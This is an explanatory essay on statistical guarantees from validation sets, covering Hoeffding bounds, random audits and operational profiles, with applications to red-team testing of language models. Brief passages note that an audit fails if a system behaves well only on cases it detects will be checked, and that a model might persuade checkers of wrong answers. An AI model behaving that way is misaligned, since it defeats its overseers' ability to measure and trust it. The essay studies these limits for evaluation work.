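# What a validation set drawn from the training distribution shows about unseen data

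## The inference from a validation score to unseen data

In machine learning, a validation set is a collection of examples that developers hold back from training and use to estimate how well a model will do on data that played no part in building it. Developers usually gather one body of data, set part of it aside at random, train on the rest, and report the score on the part set aside as performance on "unseen data". This takes little effort and exposes models that have only memorised their training examples. What else the score shows depends on which unseen data one means and what data the held-back examples can represent.

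### Splitting the data

Suppose a company that wants a spam filter collects 10,000 emails that its staff received in March, and people label each one as spam or legitimate. The developers shuffle the emails and split them into 8,000 for training, 1,000 for validation and 1,000 for a final test. The learning algorithm adjusts the filter to fit the training emails. The developers use the validation emails to choose between candidate filters. *How (and why) to create a good validation set* (Thomas, 2017) gives the example of choosing between a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) with 40 trees and one with 50. The developers then use the test emails to measure how well the chosen filter performs.

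Developers cannot measure how well a model will do on new emails by testing it on the training emails. As an extreme example, a "nearest neighbour" model gives each email the label of the most similar training example. It makes no mistakes on its own training set, because the most similar example to each email is that email itself, but it will usually make some on new emails. Seldin (2026) uses this case in *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* to explain why developers need held-back data.

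The third part is needed because choosing a filter by its validation score biases that score in the filter's favour, so measuring it fairly requires fresh emails. If the developers try forty filters on the same 1,000 validation emails and keep the best, they have partly selected for luck. Seldin compares this to picking an archer for a competition after each candidate has taken a single shot, because with enough poor archers, one of them will probably hit the bull's-eye. Calling some of the data a "test set" does not help if the developers then use it to choose. Many texts call any held-back examples used to measure a model a validation set, which does no harm as long as nobody has used those examples to pick the model.

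### Empirical and expected error

Write h for the model, x for an input (the text of an email) and y for its correct answer (spam or legitimate). A loss ℓ(h(x), y) grades the model's answer. The simplest loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer, though a loss can also weigh mistakes unequally: for a fire alarm, Seldin sets a missed fire at 3,000,000 Danish kroner and a needless call-out at 2,000. On a validation set of n examples, the empirical error is the average loss:

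L̂(h) = (1/n) · [ℓ(h(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(h(xₙ), yₙ)]

A filter that gets 50 of 1,000 test emails wrong has an empirical error of 5%, or an accuracy of 95%. The number that the developers would like to have is the expected error:

L(h) = E[ℓ(h(X), Y)] = Σ P(x, y) · ℓ(h(x), y)

Here P is the distribution, which gives the probability of each possible pair of an input and its correct answer, and the sum runs over all such pairs. Nobody can compute this sum for email, because nobody can write P down. A filter has an expected error only over a particular distribution, so the same filter will have one value for this company's March mail and another for a hospital's.

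If each validation example is drawn from P and none of them influenced the model, the model gets each one wrong with probability L(h). The empirical error is the average of n such outcomes, so its expected value is L(h), which makes it an unbiased estimate of the expected error. The error on a single validation set may be too low or too high, but the average over all the sets that could have been drawn equals L(h). Seldin explains the role of held-out data by considering what happens when an email is swapped for a fresh draw from P. Swapping a validation email leaves the trained filter unchanged, while swapping a training email may produce a different filter, fitted to the new email.

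### What i.i.d. means for a month of email

The usual assumption behind this argument is that the data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). Examples are identically distributed if they are all drawn from the same distribution, P, and independent if seeing one doesn't help someone who already knows P predict the next.

Real mail violates both assumptions. When an advertiser sends 300 near-copies of one message in an afternoon, the arrival of one makes the next more likely. If a new scam starts on 20 March, mail from the 25th follows a different distribution from mail from the 5th. Google's *Machine Learning Crash Course* gives two other everyday violations: a system that chooses advertisements partly by what the user has already seen, and a year of retail sales in which purchases change with the seasons.

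Shuffling the March emails before splitting them gives each one, early or late, the same one-in-ten chance of landing in the test set, so the training and test sets differ only by luck. The test set is then a random sample of the March emails, but shuffling does not make those emails a random sample of any larger population.

### Three meanings of "unseen data"

Google's course calls a good test score "a useful indicator of good performance on the new data in general", provided that the test set is large enough and developers do not use it repeatedly. In its "fine print", the course adds that the examples must be i.i.d. draws from a distribution that stays the same. The statement is fair under those assumptions, but without them "new data in general" can mean at least three things, and a score of 95% supports some of them much more strongly than others.

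Unseen data can mean fresh draws from the same source, such as other emails that reached the same staff in the same March but that the developers happened not to collect. If the collection was haphazard enough to count as random, the score is strong evidence of accuracy on these emails. With 1,000 test emails, that accuracy is probably within 1.5 percentage points of the 95% score.

Even an inference to new data from the same source depends on what counts as the source. Thomas describes a contest on Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions, in which models had to classify photographs of drivers as texting, eating or watching the road. If the developers shuffle the photographs before splitting them, pictures of the same person end up in both the training and validation sets, and the score estimates accuracy on further pictures of those people. An insurance company would care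 about drivers who appear nowhere in the data. To estimate accuracy on new drivers, the developers must hold back every photograph of some drivers for validation, and the score will probably be lower.

More often, "unseen data" means the inputs that will arrive in use. For the spam filter, that is the mail of April and the months after, perhaps at other companies too. The relevant expected error is then over the deployment distribution instead of P, and the 95% carries over only if the two distributions match or differ in ways that don't change the average error. Suppose that 900 of the test emails were of everyday kinds and the filter got 10 of them wrong, while the other 100 were invoices from unknown senders and it got 40 of those wrong. That makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 emails, or 95% accuracy. If such invoices make up half of April's mail and the filter's error rate on each kind stays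 the same, its accuracy falls to about 79%, even though the March score was correct.

The statistician David Hand, quoted in Chasalow and Levy's *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (2021), thought the assumption that future cases follow the distribution of the design data "perhaps more often incorrect than correct". His view is a judgement from experience rather than a count. Thomas, writing for practitioners, takes the risk seriously enough to advise against random splits wherever time matters. For a contest to predict grocery sales in Ecuador in the second half of August 2017, using data from January 2013 to 15 August 2017, Thomas advises validating on 1 to 15 August and training on everything earlier. A split by date at least makes the model predict forward, as it must in use, whereas a random split lets it fill gaps between days already in its training data.

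Finally, "unseen data" can mean any input that belongs to the task, which here includes every email that anyone could write, even one that a spammer rewords until the filter lets it through. This meaning doesn't specify a distribution, so there is no expected error to estimate. The 50 mistakes already refute the claim that the filter works on any email, but a perfect score would not have proved it either. If one in 100,000 emails is of a certain kind, a random test set of 1,000 has a 99% chance of containing none of that kind, so the filter could fail on all of them and still get a perfect score.

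### What "representative" can mean

People usually justify moving from one of these readings of a score to another by calling the test set "representative", and conclude that the result will hold in practice. Statisticians have argued over the word since the 1890s, when the Norwegian statistician Anders Kiær began urging his colleagues to survey part of a population instead of the whole. The classic study of its use is a series of four papers that William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller published in 1979 and 1980, covering non-scientific writing, the sciences, statistics and the history of the idea. Fienberg, Stigler and Tanur (2007), in *The William Kruskal Legacy*, describe the papers as tracing how probability sampling grew out of a loose notion of representativeness. Ochsner (2021), in *Representativeness of Surveys and its Analysis*, notes that Kruskal and Mosteller found more confusion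 in the statistical literature than in newspapers.

The meanings they separated are easy to state for the 1,000 test emails.

| "Representative" as | What it claims about the test emails | What a random split of the March pile delivers |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | Chance alone decided which emails went in | This, with respect to the pile |
| A miniature | Each kind of email has the same share as in the population | A rough likeness of the pile, better for common kinds than for rare ones |
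| Coverage | Every kind of email appears at least once | No assurance |
| Typical | The emails are average or ideal cases | No assurance |
| General acclaim | The developers vouch for the data | Nothing to deliver |

Random choice is a property of the procedure, while the other claims are about the sample it produced. Zhao (2020), in *Sample representation in the social sciences*, finds both ideas already in Kiær, who wanted a rational procedure and a small copy of the population, and points out that the procedure can fail to produce the copy. Neyman (1934), in *Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method*, the paper that established random sampling as the preferred approach, applied the word "representative" to the method. As Zhao explains, a method is representative for Neyman if the intervals computed from its samples miss the true value at no more than a rate fixed in advance,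 whatever the population is like. A random sample may still look odd. The course notes *Statistics and language* give the example of five random draws that all lie above the population mean. With a symmetric distribution, this happens on average once in 32 samples.

A sample has to be very large to be a miniature of its population. Ochsner repeats an old calculation in which a survey tries to match its population on eight traits, such as family size, region and occupation, each with between two and six categories. These traits combine in 57,600 ways, and one respondent for each combination would hardly be enough. Emails vary in far more than eight ways, so a miniature of them would need even more examples.

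A random sample can also fail to cover rare cases. If the March pile holds ten examples of some rare scam, a random tenth of the pile will contain none of them about 35% of the time. The developers could deliberately add examples of the scam to the test set, but then the plain average over the test set would no longer estimate the average over the mail. Coverage and likeness conflict in this way, and dataset builders mostly appeal to coverage. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, read 140 papers that introduced datasets at two leading conferences in 2021. They found that 93 appealed to coverage and 25 to the miniature (a paper could appeal to both), while 12 simply asserted that the data were representative. One of those 12 said of its questions about time, built from Wikipedia passages, that "it's representative of all the possible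 temporal-sensitive information".

So a random split guarantees only that each part is chosen at random from the data collected. Chasalow and Levy make this point about a textbook that expects "a representative sample" in each part of a split. The parts represent the original dataset, but readers tend to think they represent the world in which the model will run. Within its limits, the guarantee is strong. Chasalow and Levy cite the statistician Margaret Hogg, who held that only a random sample allows one to argue from the features one has checked to the features one cannot check. The shuffled test emails allow that kind of argument about the March pile as a whole, because chance spreads the senders' time zones and the writers' moods fairly between the parts even if nobody recorded them.

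No random draw like the shuffle connects the March pile to April's mail. The company's trade, the season, an older filter that blocked some mail upstream, and staff deleting messages before anyone collected them had all shaped the pile before it was shuffled. A developer can compare the pile with mail outside it only on features that someone has thought to measure. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) defines the population for a machine-learning dataset as all possible observations in the field of application, and acknowledges that nobody can demonstrate that a dataset is representative of a population whose distribution is unknown. By that standard, the shuffle establishes very little, because it concerns only the pile, a different and much smaller population.

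The inference from "95% on the validation set" to "95% on unseen data" has two steps. The first goes from the held-back examples to the distribution they were drawn from, and the second goes from that distribution to the inputs that matter. The question is which claims about unseen data a validation set from the training distribution justifies on its own, and what else must be true, and known to be true, for it to justify the rest.

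## What random sampling guarantees

Using held-back examples to estimate a model's error over the distribution they came from is a standard problem in statistics with a good solution. If the spam filter gets 5% of 1,000 test emails wrong, a short calculation shows how far its error over the whole distribution is likely to be from 5%. The calculation works for any model, however complicated, because it uses only the list of right and wrong answers.

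### Three conditions and a bound

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, list three conditions that together make the empirical error a sound estimate of the expected error:

- The model is independent of the validation data, so nobody has used those data to train it or to choose it.
- The validation data are an i.i.d. sample from one distribution.
- The sample is large enough for the two errors to be close.

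How large is large enough follows from an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. For n validation examples with losses between 0 and 1, and any margin ε,

P( |L̂(h) − L(h)| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nε²)

The left side is the chance of drawing a validation set whose empirical error differs from the true error by ε or more. The right side shrinks fast as n grows, and it doesn't depend on the model or the distribution P, so developers can use it without knowing P.

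Seldin proves the inequality in a few steps. Let Zᵢ be the loss on the i-th validation example, and let S be the sum of the differences Zᵢ − L(h). The empirical error exceeds L(h) by at least ε exactly when S is at least nε.

1. Under the first two conditions each Zᵢ has the expected value L(h), so the differences average zero.
2. Markov's inequality limits how often a quantity that is never negative can be large: it reaches a value a with a probability of at most its average divided by a. (If the average salary in a town is 40,000, at most a tenth of the earners can make 400,000.) Applied to e^(λS), where λ is any positive number, this gives P(S ≥ nε) ≤ E[e^(λS)] / e^(λnε).
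3. Because the examples are independent, E[e^(λS)] splits into a product of n factors, E[e^(λ(Zᵢ − L(h)))], one for each example.
4. Each factor is at most e^(λ²/8). This is Hoeffding's lemma, and it holds for any quantity that averages zero and stays within a range of width 1.
5. Together these steps give P(S ≥ nε) ≤ exp(nλ²/8 − λnε). This is true for every positive λ, and the right side is smallest at λ = 4ε, where it equals exp(−2nε²).
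6. The same argument limits the chance that the empirical error is too low by ε. Adding the two chances gives the factor of 2.

### The size of the margin

Setting the right side of the inequality to 0.05 and solving for ε gives the margin at 95% confidence, which is √(ln 40 / (2n)), or about 1.36/√n. With 1,000 validation examples the margin is ±4.3 percentage points, and with 10,000 it is ±1.4. Because of the square root, halving the margin takes four times as many examples, and a margin of one point takes about 18,400. With 1,000 examples, cutting the risk of a misleading sample from one in 20 to one in a million only widens the margin from 4.3 to 8.5 points.

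The 95% describes the procedure. If the developers drew many validation sets of 1,000 emails, at most 5% of the sets would have an empirical error more than 4.3 points from the expected error. They have only one set, and they cannot tell from it whether its error is that far off. Seldin compares this to a fair coin that happens to land heads 1,000 times in a row. Anyone who saw only those flips would misjudge the coin, but such runs almost never happen.

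For a filter that is right 95% of the time, Hoeffding's margin is wider than it has to be. The inequality must cover every possible error rate, and results vary most for a model that is wrong half the time. Seldin gives a sharper inequality that takes the observed rate into account. It uses the kl divergence, a measure of how far apart an observed rate p̂ and a true rate p are:

kl(p̂‖p) = p̂ · ln(p̂/p) + (1 − p̂) · ln((1 − p̂)/(1 − p))

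With 95% confidence, the true rate is no higher than the p at which this divergence reaches ln(20)/n. For 50 mistakes in 1,000 emails, Hoeffding's inequality caps the filter's expected error at 8.9%, while this sharper bound caps it at 6.9%. The difference is much larger when mistakes are rare. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) calculates how many test questions it takes to be confident that a model gives a ridiculous answer less than 0.052% of the time. Hoeffding's inequality requires ten million, while a Chernoff bound, which also tightens when errors are rare, requires fewer than 10,000.

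The margin on an error rate depends on how many examples the rate was measured on. If 1% of 10,000 test emails are in Portuguese, the filter's error on Portuguese mail is measured on only 100 emails, so its margin is ±13.6 points, compared with ±1.4 for the whole set. Similarly, if a filter gets 40 of 100 invoices from unknown senders wrong, the developers can say with 95% confidence only that its error on such invoices is between about 26% and 54%. If they look at twenty groups of 100 emails and want all twenty margins to hold at once, each margin has to widen to ±18.3 points, because every extra group is another chance of an unlucky sample.

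All of this assumes that the examples are independent. Suppose the 1,000 test emails are 50 advertisements with 20 near-copies of each, and the filter treats all copies of an advertisement alike. The developers then have 50 independent results, and the margin is 19 points instead of 4.3. With stronger dependence, more data may not help. Seldin notes that one can construct dependent data whose average never approaches the expected value.

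The requirement of a single distribution is easier to relax. If the examples are independent but come from a slightly different distribution each day, Hoeffding's inequality still holds, with the average of the model's expected errors over those distributions in place of L(h). Freiesleben and Zezulka mention other weaker conditions that can be enough. For a series of measurements over time, it may be enough that the process is stationary, meaning its statistical behaviour stays the same. The validation data can also play some part in choosing the model, but the margins must then be wider.

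### Averages and single cases

Even when every condition holds, the bound applies only to the average loss over the distribution. A filter with an expected error of 5% might get one in 20 emails of every kind wrong, or it might lose every message from a group of customers who send 5% of the mail and handle the rest perfectly. In either case, the bound does not guarantee that the filter will handle the next email correctly.

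An average is also hard to estimate when a few cases dominate it. Hoeffding's margin grows in proportion to the range of possible losses. In Seldin's fire alarm example, a missed fire costs 3,000,000 kroner, so with 1,000 test cases the margin on the average cost per case is about 129,000 kroner, more than 60 times the price of a needless call-out. A single missed fire among the 1,000 cases would add 3,000 kroner to the average, so the estimate depends mostly on whether the sample includes one.

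Paul Christiano's *low stakes alignment* describes when average performance is enough. A situation is low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions and only about the system's average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. When the inputs change, the system may do badly for a while, but its operators retrain it before the total harm becomes large. A newsletter filter is low-stakes because a lost newsletter hardly matters, but a chatbot that might give someone working instructions for a chemical weapon is not, because one answer could be a disaster and retraining would come too late.

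### Failures that are missing from the sample

When a single failure would be serious, developers hope to see none in the validation set. If a model fails with probability p on each case, the chance that n independent cases contain no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, a paper on small early medical trials, sets this chance equal to 5% and solves for p. The result, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), is the highest failure rate still plausible after n cases without a failure. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, this rate is roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Seldin's sharper inequality also gives exactly 1 − 0.05^(1/n) when the observed error is zero.

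*R-BED* (2026) uses the exact formula to show how many trials without a failure a test of an AI system needs: 29 to bound the failure rate below 10%, 299 for 1%, and 2,995 for 0.1%.

| Validation examples | Hoeffding's margin at 95% confidence | Highest plausible failure rate after no failures | Chance of missing a failure that occurs once in 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±13.6 points | 3% | 99% |
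| 1,000 | ±4.3 points | 0.3% | 90% |
| 10,000 | ±1.4 points | 0.03% | 37% |
| 100,000 | ±0.4 points | 0.003% | 0.005% |

Drug companies apply the rule to side effects that no patient had during the trials, both across all patients and within groups by age or sex. Regulators also want them to apply it to some side effects that people report only after a drug goes on sale. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that this can make a side effect look more common than it is. The rule gives an upper limit, and the true rate may be far lower, or zero.

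The limits are uncomfortably high for safety tests of language models, such as red-team tests, in which people or programs try to provoke a model into harmful output. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that a model with no harmful output in 520 prompts could still produce it as often as once in 174 prompts. With 2,100 prompts, the size of the largest test it reviews, the limit is once in 701. A model that produces harmful output once in 1,000 prompts has a 73% chance of producing none on StrongREJECT, a public set of 313 prompts. Getting that chance below 5% takes about 3,000 prompts.

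Failures can be much rarer than this and still matter. A failure that occurs once in 10 million cases has a less than 10% chance of appearing in a test of 1 million. If the model then handles a billion requests a day, the failure will occur about 100 times a day. This can happen even when the test and deployment distributions are identical, because deployment involves so many more cases. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that testers would need about three billion runs without a failure to show by sampling alone that a program fails at most once in a billion runs. They need fewer if they can prove mathematically that most inputs are safe. If a proof covers all but a thousandth of the inputs, weighted by how often they occur, three million runs without a failure on the remaining inputs are enough.

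Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict failures too rare to appear in the test, assuming that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. A language model picks its words partly at random, so a query it refuses once may produce a harmful answer on the hundredth attempt. For every query in the test, they measure the probability of a harmful answer, which they call the elicitation probability, rather than recording only a pass or a fail. They then take the ten highest probabilities, transform them so that the extremes should lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of queries, and extend the line to the number of queries expected in deployment.

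In one experiment, Jones and colleagues used queries designed to get instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, while a simpler method's forecast was too low 72% of the time. That is accurate enough to help developers decide which dangers to work on before a release. But the forecast has no guarantee like Hoeffding's, because it depends on the line staying straight beyond the data, and Jones and colleagues acknowledge that the result is sensitive to which queries are in the test.

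### Which distributions have to match

The proof of Hoeffding's inequality does not use the training distribution. The validation examples must come from P, the distribution over which L(h) is averaged, but the model can come from anywhere. Freiesleben and Zezulka note that developers need not even have trained it for the problem on which they test it. Someone could have trained a filter on another company's mail in 2015, or written it by hand as a list of forbidden words. In either case, testing it on 1,000 random emails from this April will measure its expected error over this April's mail to within 4.3 points.

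For a score to hold in use, the validation distribution has to match the deployment distribution. A validation set drawn from the training distribution meets this condition only if the training distribution also matches deployment. Training the filter on mail similar to what it will receive in use will probably reduce its mistakes and so improve the score, but it doesn't affect whether the score can be trusted.

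Two AI safety researchers, Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah, arrived at this distinction in a public exchange in 2020. They were discussing a proposal by Christiano for getting forecasts from a model without relying on it to handle unfamiliar questions. People would answer a random sample of the questions of interest. Developers would train a model to predict those answers, then use it only on the remaining questions.

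Hubinger accepted that i.i.d. data provide guarantees. For instance, the rate of catastrophic behaviour on the validation set limits the rate to expect in deployment. But he doubted that anyone ever has such data, because using some examples for training and others in deployment already makes the two groups different. He liked the proposal for a property he called verifiability, meaning that people can check any of the model's answers against the answer a well-informed person would give. If they choose at random which answers to check, they get a representative sample of the model's average behaviour on the questions it actually faces.

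Shah asked how checking deployed answers at random differed from testing the model on a validation set. He argued that it amounts to splitting the deployment data into a part for validation and a part where people rely on the model. Random choice makes the two parts i.i.d., so the usual validation guarantee applies, and he saw no need for a new term. Hubinger replied that it was still worth noticing that the training data no longer had to match anything. Shah agreed, but added that in practice developers also want matching training data, because that is what makes the validation score high. Hubinger accepted Shah's conclusion that the match between training and validation data matters for capability, while the match between validation and deployment data matters for safety.

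Shah was right about the statistics, since Hoeffding's inequality applies unchanged to random checks of deployed answers. Hubinger's emphasis is still useful in practice because it directs attention from the old data to the live cases. The summary about safety needs Hubinger's own qualification that random checks give a guarantee only about the average, and that preventing rare catastrophes takes something more.

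Hubinger suggested extending the idea so that checkers need not work out the correct answer themselves if the model could convince them that its own answer was right. Shah pointed out that this assumes that whatever convinces a person is true, and they did not settle the question. Random sampling cannot solve this problem, because if the checkers are easy to persuade, a random sample gives a precise estimate of how often they object, which may be much lower than the model's error rate.

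### Random audits of live cases

For a random audit of the spam filter, the developers could stop changing it at the end of March and let it sort April's 200,000 emails. A random number generator then picks 1,000 of them, including some that went to the spam folder, and people label these without seeing how the filter classified them. With 95% confidence, the share of the sample that the filter got wrong is within 4.3 percentage points of its error rate over all 200,000.

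Since nobody checks the same email twice, the draws are not quite independent. If the emails drawn so far contain more mistakes than average, the ones left contain fewer. Seldin explains that this can only help, because it pulls later draws back towards the true average, and Hoeffding proved that the same bound holds. The bound does not depend on the size of the batch, so 1,000 checks are enough for a margin of 4.3 points whether the filter sorted 20,000 emails or 20 million.

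The emails don't have to be i.i.d. either. The proof still holds if April's mail includes 300 near-copies of one advertisement and a scam that began on the 20th, because all the randomness it requires comes from how the sample is drawn. Freiesleben and Zezulka list a random sample from an underlying population among the conditions that can replace i.i.d. data. This is very useful for an audit, because developers can draw emails at random even though they can't control what mail arrives.

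The cases must be chosen at random. User complaints can't replace a random sample, because people complain about the mistakes they notice, and a customer whose message went to the spam folder may never find out. Checking only the emails the filter was unsure about helps find mistakes but gives a poor estimate of how common they are. The developers also must not report the filter's score on emails they used to adjust it. Even a random audit would mislead if a system could tell which cases people would check, and behaved well on those but differently on the rest.

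Audits take labour, and sometimes the correct answer cannot be obtained. A bank can see whether its borrowers repaid their loans, but not whether the applicants it turned down would have. Rare failures are also as hard to find in an audit as in any other sample. If 1,000 checked emails contain no mistakes, there could still be up to 600 among the 200,000, by the rule of three at 95% confidence.

Developers also learn the filter's error on April's mail from an audit only after the filter has made its mistakes. Checking a few emails every day shortens the delay, which is good enough in Christiano's low-stakes setting, where people can retrain the system before the damage adds up. For May's mail, the emails checked in April are again a sample from an earlier distribution.

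## When the input distribution is known

A random audit has to wait for users to send inputs, but developers can test much earlier if someone has specified a distribution that a computer can sample from. Software engineers call this random testing. In *Bounding Random Test Set Size with Computational Learning Theory*, Walkinshaw, Foster and colleagues (2024) define it by a set of possible inputs, a distribution over that set and a number of draws. The distribution may be uniform, or it may imitate how people will use the program.

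Hoeffding's inequality is best suited to this case, because a computer can draw every input independently from the same distribution after the developers have finished the model. If a program can also check the answers, drawing more inputs takes only computing time. Drawing more inputs doesn't settle where the distribution came from or how it relates to the inputs users will send.

### Defined, estimated and stipulated distributions

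Sometimes the task itself fixes the distribution. Suppose a model has to multiply two ten-digit numbers, each drawn with equal probability from all ten-digit numbers. Its expected error is its average error over those pairs, and there is nothing more to find out about P. The same goes for a program that checks tickets in a lottery whose rules make every combination equally likely. It also goes for an automated driver if people only want to know how it performs in one fixed simulator. (Walkinshaw and colleagues tested a driver in a simulator called CARLA.)

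For most software, someone has to estimate the distribution from records of use. If m of the M requests in a log are of one kind, the obvious estimate of that kind's share is m/M. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) propose an interval instead, because with a short log the estimate also depends on prior belief. The interval runs from m/(s + M) to (m + s)/(s + M), where s is the weight given to the prior belief, measured in requests. With s = 2, the interval is 18% to 27% for a kind that makes up 4 of 20 requests, and 19.8% to 20.8% for one that makes up 40 of 200.

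The narrower interval understates the uncertainty. Its ends are the average estimates under different prior beliefs, so it leaves out the luck of which requests were in the log. Even if the 200 requests are a random sample, that luck puts a margin of about 5.5 percentage points on either side of 20%. The log also covers only past requests, from whoever was using the system then.

Other distributions are stipulated, which means that somebody declares them. A tester without usage figures may decide that half the prompts will be in English, or may draw inputs uniformly because that is easiest to program. This is a reasonable way to start, but a reader can't tell from the statistics whether someone measured the shares or made them up, because a bound computed from 10,000 draws is equally tight either way.

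### Operational profiles

Software reliability engineers have worked with explicit input distributions for decades. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo et al., 2025) quotes the standard definition of software reliability as the probability that a program runs without failure for a specified period in a specified environment. An operational profile specifies the environment by stating how often each kind of input will occur. *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* (Musa, 1993) sets out a systematic way to draw one up.

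John Musa, who managed software at Bell Labs in the 1970s, explains the method with an example in StickyMinds' *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*. Fone Follower, a disguised version of an AT&T product, forwards a subscriber's voice and fax calls to whatever number the subscriber has entered for that time. The testers proceed as follows:

1. They divide the program's work into operations, such as entering a phone number or processing a fax call.
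2. They state the probability of each operation.
3. They share out the test cases in those proportions. Fax calls received 17% of the 500 test cases, or 85.
4. Within an operation, they choose among the variants with equal probability. One variant of a fax call goes to a number in the local calling area.
5. They run the tests, choosing operations at random according to the profile, and infer from the failures how often the program will fail in use.

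If kind k makes up a share pₖ of the inputs and the program fails on a proportion θₖ of them, the overall failure probability is

λ = p₁θ₁ + p₂θ₂ + … + p_Kθ_K

When the tests follow the profile, the proportion that fail estimates λ directly. Musa also allows tests to run critical operations more often than the profile prescribes, in which case the proportion no longer estimates λ directly.

Even a careful profile is partly assumed. The share of fax calls may come from call records, but the equal probabilities within fax calls were chosen for convenience. Musa suggests taking the figures from earlier releases, similar systems, the business case for a new product, field data or, failing those, reasonable estimates, and he thinks a profile with errors is far better than none. That is surely right for deciding what to test first, but less clearly so for quoting a failure rate, because any error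 in the shares carries over into λ.

As evidence for the method, Musa reports that customer-reported problems fell by a factor of ten after AT&T applied it to a telephone switching system. This suggests that the method produces better software, but it doesn't show that the inferred failure rates were accurate. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) does mention some industrial experience in which later use confirmed predictions from representative tests.

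### One program, two mixes

Suppose a call-forwarding program fails on 0.1% of voice calls and 5% of fax calls. Its overall failure rate depends on what fraction of the calls are faxes.

| Mix of A and B | Failures on A, as a share of all calls | Failures on B, as a share of all calls | Overall failure rate | Chance of 100 calls without a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95/5 | 0.095% | 0.25% | 0.345% | 71% |
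| 70/30 | 0.07% | 1.5% | 1.57% | 21% |

An office with the 70/30 mix sees more than four times as many failures per call as one with the 95/5 mix running the same program. Testing more calls from the 95/5 mix would not reveal this difference, only estimate the 0.345% failure rate more precisely. Recording separate failure rates for A and B is more useful, because anyone who knows the new mix can then compute the overall failure rate, as long as the two rates stay the same.

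Littlewood and Strigini take it as obvious that an operating system's reliability differs greatly from one site to another. When they wrote, they saw no way to predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another, because nobody knew how to measure what makes an environment demanding. The two-kind example avoids that difficulty only because it assumes that only the kind of call matters.

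### Profiles for neural networks

A telephone program has a short list of operations, but there is no such list for photographs. In *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation and Operational Profiles*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) therefore divide the space of possible inputs into small cells and treat each cell as a kind of input. They make the cells smaller than the shortest distance between two examples with different correct answers, so that each cell should have a single correct answer. They estimate the probability that an input falls in a cell from how densely the existing data lie around it. They then draw random points within the cell and count how many the model gets wrong. The overall failure probability is the sum of the cells' failure rates, each weighted by the probability of its cell, as in Musa's method.

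The main demonstration by Zhao and colleagues uses a challenge from the company Siemens Mobility, in which a model classifies points in a square. The points come from a fixed distribution that the entrants do not know. Zhao and colleagues divided the square into 62,500 cells. The unweighted average error over the cells was 0.30%. Weighting each cell by how likely points are to fall in it raised the average to 0.49%, because the model makes most of its mistakes near the middle of the square, where points are most common.

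On ordinary test points, however, the model's error was 1.8%, almost four times the weighted estimate. Zhao and colleagues take the low error within cells as a sign that the model is robust. Part of the gap may instead arise because, in cells that contain no data, they treat the majority answer of the model under test as correct. If the model gets such a cell entirely wrong, the method counts it as entirely right. They acknowledge that this is a strong assumption for a model that performs very poorly in some regions. If the test points were random draws from the challenge's distribution, 1.8% is the safer figure.

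The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so applying the method to images requires shortcuts. For MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Zhao and colleagues compressed each image to eight numbers and examined only the 170,000 most probable cells. Weighting by the profile changed the average error from 10.7% to 3.7%, so the estimate depends heavily on the profile being right.

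They had estimated that profile from the existing dataset, assuming it was a random sample of the inputs in use. They point out that this assumption often fails because developers collect balanced data so that the model will do well on every category. Ordinary accuracy testing tacitly relies on the same assumption. They propose estimating the profile from raw operational data instead, which takes less work than building a test set because nobody has to label the examples.

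A profile also matters less for some kinds of testing. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021), which extends the method to underwater and ground vehicles, distinguishes assessment testing from debug testing. The goal of debug testing is to find as many failures as possible, so the share of tests that fail does not estimate how often the model will fail in use.

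### Profiles for language models

For a language model, the kinds of input in a profile might be factual questions, coding and summarising. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues argue that a benchmark cannot replace such a profile. Its designers choose questions to compare models, and the resulting mix may be unlike any user's. A programmer who works only in Python and the company that sells the model to everyone need differently weighted averages.

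The method assumes that every task starts in a fresh session. In a long conversation, or when an agent keeps memory between tasks, an early mistake can cause later ones. The outcomes are then dependent, even if the task frequencies in the profile are correct.

Tunctürk and colleagues extend this method to systems that combine several models. In their case study, three models each read the European Chemicals Agency's page on a substance and list its official hazard statements, and the system keeps the statements that a majority report. They specify an input mix of 20% substances with one hazard statement and 80% with more than one. They submitted nine substances to each model ten times. No model failed on the substances with one statement. On the others, the three models failed in 0 of 70, 7 of 69 and 30 of 70 runs.

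From these results they estimate that the voting system's failure probability is between 3.6% and 6.2%, a range of 2.6 points that reflects different prior beliefs about the models. When they let the 20% share vary between 5% and 35%, the range widened to 3.8 points. They conclude that, for this interval, limited evidence about the models weakens the claim more than uncertainty about usage does.

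The comparison depends on the 5–35% interval, which Tunctürk and colleagues chose as an illustration. The evidence about the models is also weaker than the number of runs suggests, because ten runs on one substance are not ten independent cases. When they counted each substance once, the range for the voting system was 4.8% to 40.7%. The nine substances were not a random sample either.

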